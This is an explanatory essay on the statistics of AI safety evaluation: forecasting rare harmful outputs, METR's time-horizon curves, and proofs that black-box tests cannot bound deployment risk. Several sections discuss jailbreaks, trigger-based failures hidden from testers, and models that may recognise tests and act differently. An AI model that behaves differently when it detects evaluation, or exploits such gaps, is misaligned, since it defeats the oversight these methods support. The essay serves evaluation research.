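For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that several Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

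Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so an error band of a factor of ten in each direction would have fallen well short of 90% coverage. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

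Looking for one particular sentence is a narrow way to measure harm. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted any that contained a key term, such as an ingredient. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, sampling can't measure very small probabilities, which leaves less room for large errors. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, the method's average error was half that of the simpler method.

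In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the largest deployment in the main test had 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at much larger scales, but checking it on a billion queries would require running all of them.

### Asking the same question again

Most benchmarks sample one or a few responses per prompt, which is too few to estimate an elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they compared the response a model produced by choosing the most likely token at every step with 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

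| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe on one attempt but differ by 10 percentage points after 10,000 attempts. Some of the responses counted as harmful may be grading errors. If the automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if every response were harmless. It flagged at least one of Olmo's responses to only 17.9% of requests, which suggests it makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

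Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 90 risky prompts 100 times each on four models. Many categories of risk appeared free of failures with three samples per prompt, but failures appeared in many more categories with 100. Some increase was inevitable because extra samples can only add to the number of prompts with a failure, but repeated sampling also gives a failure rate for each prompt.

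Broadwater forecasts incidents by multiplying the average failure rate by the expected number of queries. For 100,000 queries, this gives 5,361 harmful responses from Gemma 3N E4B and 1,262 from GPT-OSS-20B, a ratio of about 4. The ratio depends heavily on the definition of failure. It rises to 11 if failures to refuse also count, and drops to 2.5 if incoherent answers count as well. The forecasts apply only to traffic that resembles the 90 prompts.

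The 9,000 responses per model come from 90 prompts, so they are far from independent. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the design effect would be 50.5, and the responses would provide as much information about new prompts as 178 independent responses. Sampling more responses per prompt would improve the estimates for those 90 prompts but barely reduce the uncertainty about others.

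### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. Angell and colleagues make the modified model by activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They multiply each harmful response by a weight:

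weight = probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Each response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified model, which is a density ratio for responses instead of prompts. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the modified model gives it once in 20. The answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002. Among 500 responses from the modified model, about 25 will contain the answer, so the estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none contained the answer.

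Angell and colleagues report that the method matches direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and that it can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which would contain about one failure at that rate, so the evidence is weaker for the rarest failures.

They then used the method to measure how much wording matters. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to get around the safety training. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful response. For one paraphrase, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the estimate was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for its paraphrases.

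Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this test was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set and, if they split individual paraphrases at random, nearly every request had versions in both. Ecologists have the same problem when they randomly assign clustered field sites to cross-validation folds.

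### When the modified model fails in different ways

Importance sampling can only reweight failures that the modified model produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares it with an extrapolation method that relies less on seeing every form of failure. In one example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing information through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality check. Two thousand responses usually contain no failures either before or after safety fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the training helped.

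ALE compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each next token. It reverses the change made by fine-tuning and continues past the original model until failures become common. The researchers then count failures in one batch of 1,024 responses and use the token probabilities of the failing responses to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes along this path. They extend that trend back to the fine-tuned model to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

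Importance sampling was often more accurate on short expressions, where failures take a single form, but it was sometimes far off on longer code. For one task with a true failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, two importance sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. The 95% intervals didn't indicate the error, since even their upper ends were more than 35 times too low. None of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among the failures from the modified model. An evaluator can't detect this support gap in the responses without the direct counts that importance sampling is meant to replace.

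ALE also has large errors, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. ALE requires access to both versions of the model, and Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from Qwen3-8B.

### Does the tail continue?

Every forecast of the worst query assumes that the pattern in the highest test scores continues at even higher scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into three main parts: random noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input that the test missed.

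Noise affects the forecasts even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the line depends on only a few scores. With ten scores, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Curvature in the tail can cause errors in either direction. For example, if the scores have an upper limit, the line continues past it and the forecast is too high.

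The forecast is too low when the test queries lack a kind of input that causes failures in deployment. Suppose that in the earlier example, one query in 20,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time. There is a 95% chance that the 1,000 test queries would include no such query, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1 in 60. But those 100,000 queries would include about five jailbreaks, so the true maximum would be at least 1 in 2, or 30 times the forecast. The test scores could fit the line perfectly despite this error.

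Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on 85,601 real WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. For eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, they measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. When they used 44 prompts to forecast larger deployments, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend as models got larger.

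Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and choosing the worst deployment size for each model makes the errors look larger. But a bigger sample does not reliably reduce the errors. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used test samples of different sizes to forecast the highest score on a similar measure among ten times as many prompts. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. An evaluator who corrected for the error seen at one sample size could make the forecast worse at another.

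Attackers also complicate forecasting because they don't choose their queries at random. They keep what works and change what doesn't, so a thousand attempts by a skilled attacker may find rarer failures than a million ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adaptive attackers or any other change in the distribution of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest fine-tuning the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts to about a third. Their first attempts on these prompts went wrong because the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Asterisks are not offensive words, so the risk scores and the forecasts improved anyway.

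## METR's time horizons: models more capable than the tasks can measure

Forecasts of rare failures extend a line past the highest score in a test. METR has to extrapolate in a similar way to estimate what length of task a model would fail when it already completes most of the longest tasks in the suite. METR's published 50% time horizon is a point on a fitted curve. As models improved, that point moved towards the longest tasks in the suite, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve. By early 2026, the choice of curve could change a leading model's horizon by several hours.

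### From human times to a horizon

METR's task suite for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about one second up to 30 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it with the same instructions as the AI agent, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours, that is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

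The contractors don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire rather than by someone who already knows the code.

Each model attempts each task several times, and an automated scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for the chance of success on a task of human length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

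Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h / t)^β. With a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is h · (1/4)^(1/β). In this example it is 1 hour, but it would be 15 minutes if β were 0.5.

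A 50% chance of success at a given length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Some uses need far higher reliability than 50% or 80%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains.

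### Resampling the task suite

METR calculates the error band with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as if it were the population and draws new samples from it. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so the bootstrap has three levels:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
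3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the resulting data and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families matters because results within a family are correlated, just as results for prompts from one template are.

METR says its intervals have historically extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction, and further for models near the limit of the suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the first version of the suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was more than four times the estimate. In some resamples, the model failed so few tasks that a very long horizon fitted the results well.

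Adding more long tasks helped narrow the uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours on the new suite, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate is nearly the same as on the old suite, but the upper end of the interval fell by half.

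The next models soon reached the limits of the larger suite. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart three weeks after releasing the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR published an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about results above 16 hours.

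The shortage of long tasks matters more when the curve is shallow. With β = 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.6, doubling the length of a task from h to 2h lowers the predicted success rate by only 10 percentage points. An error of 10 points in the measured success rate on long tasks therefore moves the horizon by a factor of about 2. Even if the 31 longest tasks were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 9 points.

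### Better results, shorter horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on modelling choices. The analysis mostly used Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at every task under 15 minutes. Although this was better than its actual performance, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

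A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the results on one-minute tasks help determine where it crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by the negative logarithm of the curve's predicted probability of failure, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is penalised ten times as heavily as a failure on a task at 50%. Reducing these penalties makes the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

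The table compares the two curves. Its percentages come from putting METR's two horizons into the formula, with 80% horizons of about 1 hour 10 minutes and 2 hours.

| Human time for the task | Success predicted from actual results | Success predicted if all short tasks pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
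| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 10% |

The curves nearly agree between 4 and 8 hours and then separate. At 30 hours, the end of the suite, the first curve still predicts success more than a third of the time. Longer tasks would show which curve was more accurate. Without them, occasional failures on trivial tasks partly determine the estimate for day-long projects. The same change to the data made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models, probably because the suite had more tasks on both sides of their horizons.

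A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 worked in the same way. The fitting procedure included a penalty on β², a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. When a curve flattens, it pivots around the middle of the data. This lengthened the horizon for strong models, whose 50% points lie to the right of the middle, and tended to shorten it for weak ones. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

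### Curves the data cannot choose between

METR also tried other kinds of curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%. Others had thicker tails, gave all models the same slope, or used survival analysis to model failure. Some smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than the published one.

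METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it from the others. The logistic curve with a common slope did best. By METR's figures, it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published estimate. But several other methods predicted the missing families nearly as well. This cross-validation also cannot test predictions for tasks longer than 30 hours, because the suite contains none. Meyer and Pebesma's error curve had the same limitation with unfamiliar environments.

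*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay to models' results on mathematics problems. Under exponential decay, the chance of success halves each time a fixed amount of human time is added. The two formulas ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but their predictions differ widely for tasks far beyond the horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, exponential decay gives a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of success on a 120-hour task, or about 0.1%, whereas the logistic curve for Opus 4.6 gives 20%.

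The bootstrap interval doesn't include this disagreement because METR fits the same kind of curve to every resample. The interval shows how much the horizon would change with a different draw of tasks, assuming a logistic curve is right. Resampling also can't add a 100-hour task to a suite that has none. A Gaussian process would at least let the curve bend, though the analyst would have to assume how sharply. METR also considered more flexible curves, but it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and its pipeline already requires about 300,000 fits.

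Most of the alternatives left the estimate for Opus 4.6 inside its published interval. This offers limited reassurance because the interval was very wide.

### How long the tasks really take

The formula treats the human time t as known, but the times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too long by chance, so a model that completes them looks more capable than it is.

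METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the task times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the standard estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It also brought the horizons from four kinds of curve much closer together, to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. However, the correction itself extrapolates beyond the data. Adding as much noise as the times already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

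Correcting for failed human attempts moves the horizons in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that defeated several people can look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including ordinary uncertainty about the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error could arise if METR's contractors were consistently slower or faster than the professionals readers have in mind, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

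A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon as much as any of these choices. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop just shows how sensitive a horizon is to small numbers of tasks. The bootstrap captures this sensitivity, though not the effect of the choice of curve.

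### A flat stretch in the scale

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that can only rise and is shared by all the models. They also let individual tasks and task families be harder or easier than their length suggests.

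The fitted line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a 30-minute task in this suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold on METR's chart.

Their method predicted held-out task families better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which is the clearest evidence that the bootstrap intervals omit a real source of error. The omission was easier to see in the middle of the suite than at the top, since the middle has many tasks and narrower intervals. For the strongest models,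 the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each model without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record relative ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

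Their analysis doesn't solve the problem of longer tasks. They see no reason in advance why the line relating a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans should stay the same beyond the current range. It could become flat or steep again. If it became flat after 30 hours, a small gain in ability would carry a model from day-long tasks to week-long ones. If it became steep, horizons would stall while models kept improving. Fitting a straight line to the new data could hide either change, so they recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human completion time whenever tasks are added to a suite.

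### Longer tasks and open-ended ones

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind METR's original chart took people 8 hours or less, and calls for much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks in their update of 20 November 2026.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models on the extended chart, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had already argued from February results that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the new measurements support this.

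Timing people on tasks this long is difficult. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that most of its longer tasks lacked timed human attempts, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people could distort the apparent rate of progress.

In the update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore gives little indication of how a model will do on a research task that might take a person an afternoon but can't be checked automatically.

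Part of the explanation may be how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and the original suite consists of such tasks. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so evaluators who want gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance have to make them more realistic than the tasks developers train on. The suite probably resembles models' training tasks more than the work people use them for.

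Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap by comparing 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

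The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than from METR measurements. Another objection, which he discusses in an addendum, is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of requests at every length can't be completed as stated, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that cuts the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7.

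This objection explains some of the gap, but the gap remains because deployment includes impossible requests. METR's own measurements also vary widely by kind of work. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

### Extending the trend

Many forecasts use the trend in horizons across models, which is more robust than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every human completion time were twice what it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. For example, if METR's strongest contractors attempted the hardest tasks, METR would underestimate the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler could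 not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

If a leading model has a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, it is about two doublings short of a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. Models would reach that horizon in mid-2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, or around the start of 2028 if they double every 6.5 months, which is close to the long-run rate METR gave in January 2026. They would reach a year of work, or 2,000 hours, 20 months from November 2026 at the faster rate and 37 months from then at the slower one. Halving the starting horizon would delay each date by only one doubling time.

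The forecast depends even more on the shape of the trend. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months and the forecast horizon becomes infinite. After the first three doublings, the horizon is only about 1.2 times what it would be with a constant doubling time, so intervals that span a factor of 2 in each direction can't reliably distinguish the two trends.

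METR gives a real example from the AI Futures timelines model, a forecast of when AI will automate coding and research. One of its settings controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. There is little data on this setting, and changing it can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit a curve that eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sensible reason to leave the ceiling out of a chart, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

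The same difficulty occurs in time series unrelated to AI. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared forecasting models that were nearly as accurate as the best one on data such as electricity use. On most of the datasets, at almost every forecasted point, at least two of these models disagreed by more than half the best model's error score. Disagreement usually grew as the forecasts went further into the future. Reporting only the most accurate model's forecast hides this disagreement. Publishing the forecasts of all the nearly equal models would reveal it, but they could all still miss a change that has no precedent in the data.

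### Thresholds and safety margins

A developer that sets a limit on capability needs to respond at a lower measured value, because the true value may be higher than the measured one and will keep rising until the next test. Suppose the developer tests every six months and wants stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches a 160-hour horizon. If the error band extends to twice the measured value, a measurement of 80 hours could mean a true horizon of 160. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they also grow by a factor of 3.2 between tests, so the measurement that triggers a response should be 160 / (2 × 3.2), or 25 hours. If they double every 6.5 months, the trigger can be 42 hours.

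This margin covers sampling error and expected growth. Allowing a further factor of 1.5 for the choice of curve lowers the 25-hour trigger to about 17 hours. Multiplying the factors is cautious, because the errors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. For judgement-heavy work, no multiple of the horizon gives a meaningful margin, because the evidence doesn't link success to how long a task takes humans.

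Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires at different levels of risk. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one of the policy's thresholds applies when Anthropic either observes or expects improvement in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from other inputs such as more computing power.

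METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the policy's baseline is similar to METR's, the threshold of 2 lies in the middle of the interval, and the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Requiring proof that the rate exceeds 2 would mean waiting until the lower end of the interval passed 2, whereas requiring proof that it is below 2 would have triggered the threshold much earlier, when the upper end passed 2.

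Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said in early November that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

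A threshold that takes expectations into account lets a company act before a test confirms the danger, which is useful when tests lag behind the models. But it also makes the decision depend on a forecast, and outsiders can do little to check this one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even the researchers who saw that evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

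## Proofs that tests alone cannot bound deployment risk

Forecasts of longer time horizons and rarer failures assume that a pattern in the test results continues outside the test. Evaluators need some assumption of this kind, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model always does harm when a prompt has a certain feature and otherwise behaves perfectly. The feature occurs in 1 in 100,000 test prompts and 1 in 10 prompts in real use. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which is correct for prompts like those in the test, but the model fails on 10% of prompts in real use.

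The null result would be just as likely if half of all deployment prompts had the feature, or all of them, so it places no limit on harm in deployment. Setting a limit requires an assumption that links testing to deployment, such as a cap on the density ratio. If no input is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing, and the model responds to each input as it did in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most W times the test failure rate. With an upper bound of 0.03% on the test rate, a cap of 10 limits the deployment rate to 0.3%. In the counterexample, W is at least 10,000, so the limit is at least 300% and excludes no possible failure rate.

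### Two models with the same test results

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turned this idea into a theorem that covers every method of estimating risk from test results. The feature is called a trigger. It has probability ε in testing and δ in deployment, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator runs m tests drawn at random from the evaluation distribution. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that has the trigger. For at least one of them, the expected error of the evaluator's estimate is at least

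(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

With m = 10,000, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, this is 0.025 × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points.

The proof has four steps:

1. The two models respond identically unless the trigger is present. The chance that m tests all miss it, and so give the same results for both models, is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. In deployment, the average harm from the two models differs by at least δL, here 10 percentage points.
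3. An evaluator who sees the same results has to give the same estimate for both models. If the estimate is closer to one model's true risk, it misses the other's by at least half the gap.
4. If either model is equally likely to be the one under test, the chance of such a miss is at least half of (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by half the gap gives the bound.

The same argument supports a bound twice as large. When the results are identical, an estimate of 3% is 3 points too high for the safe model and 7 points too low for the unsafe one. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 10 points, so they average at least 5. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 4.5 points. An evaluator who skipped the test and always answered 5% would be wrong by 5 points, so running 10,000 tests reduces the average error by at most about half a point.

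### What a larger test can do

The table shows how Srivastava's bound falls as the test grows, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Number of tests | Chance that the test includes the trigger | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.9 points |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.1 points |

A large enough test will find this trigger. But the evaluator doesn't know how rare the trigger is. With a million tests, the bound is again 2.3 points if the trigger occurs once in 10 million test prompts. If every deployment prompt contained the trigger, the bound would be 23 points.

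The theorem assumes that the evaluator has no access to deployment inputs, which is often too pessimistic. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers rarely test a self-driving car in snow, and a customer drives it in a snowy region. A developer who knew where its customers lived could test in snow. If a tenth of real prompts contain a trigger, the chance that 100 prompts drawn at random from real use all miss it is about 1 in 38,000. This is a strong argument for testing models by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, although a model that recognises the replay as a test might still behave differently.

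### Testers who choose their own prompts

For red-teamers, who adapt each prompt to the model's earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

(εL / 4) · (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0002 percentage points, roughly a ten-thousandth of the bound for random testing.

The bound is so low because the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so every prompt a tester might choose has the same probability ε of containing it. Prompts in real use then also contain it with probability ε on average, and the unsafe model does little harm. Srivastava acknowledges this. The theorem shows that a tester can miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, which was already clear from the arithmetic of null results, but not that a skilled red team must miss one that affects a tenth of real use.

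A well-hidden trigger can be common in use only if something in deployment depends on information that testers lack. A cryptographic version of the theorem shows that this is possible in principle, under standard but unproven assumptions.

Kaur gives a more hopeful calculation for adaptive testing. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The campaign's success rate against safe models matters as much as its success rate against unsafe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and measuring them would require models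 already known to be safe or unsafe.

### Inspecting the model's internals

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who can use a probe on the model's internals to guess whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe detects 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of deployment prompts, the true share with the trigger is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. The evaluator combines this share with the average harm on triggered and other inputs to estimate overall risk.

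Besides the model's internals, this result relies on a random sample of deployment prompts, the source of the 13.5%. An evaluator with such a sample could instead run the model on it and grade the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 4,600 graded answers would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Srivastava's formula requires about 340,000 deployment prompts and as many test prompts to reach the same accuracy with this probe.

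Even those numbers are too optimistic when the trigger is rare in testing. The evaluator has to use the test to estimate the harm on triggered inputs, and 340,000 test prompts would contain about three triggered prompts and about 17,000 false alarms. The paper's correction for false alarms also contains an algebraic mistake. If every triggered response in the 10% example were harmful and no others were, the correction would give a harm rate of 74% on triggered inputs instead of 100%.

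Access to internals could still help an evaluator who has no deployment inputs. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) considers two models that differ only in how they use a feature that barely varies in the test data. Their test results are nearly the same, but their behaviour diverges once the feature starts to vary. Language would be such a feature if a model were tested only in English and then used in other languages. An evaluator who can read the models' structure may be able to tell them apart. When a vendor offers only an API, the paper recommends arrangements such as vendor-side audits.

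This kind of inspection is hard with language models, as Donnelly and colleagues found when they tried to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations.

### The Ben-David bound

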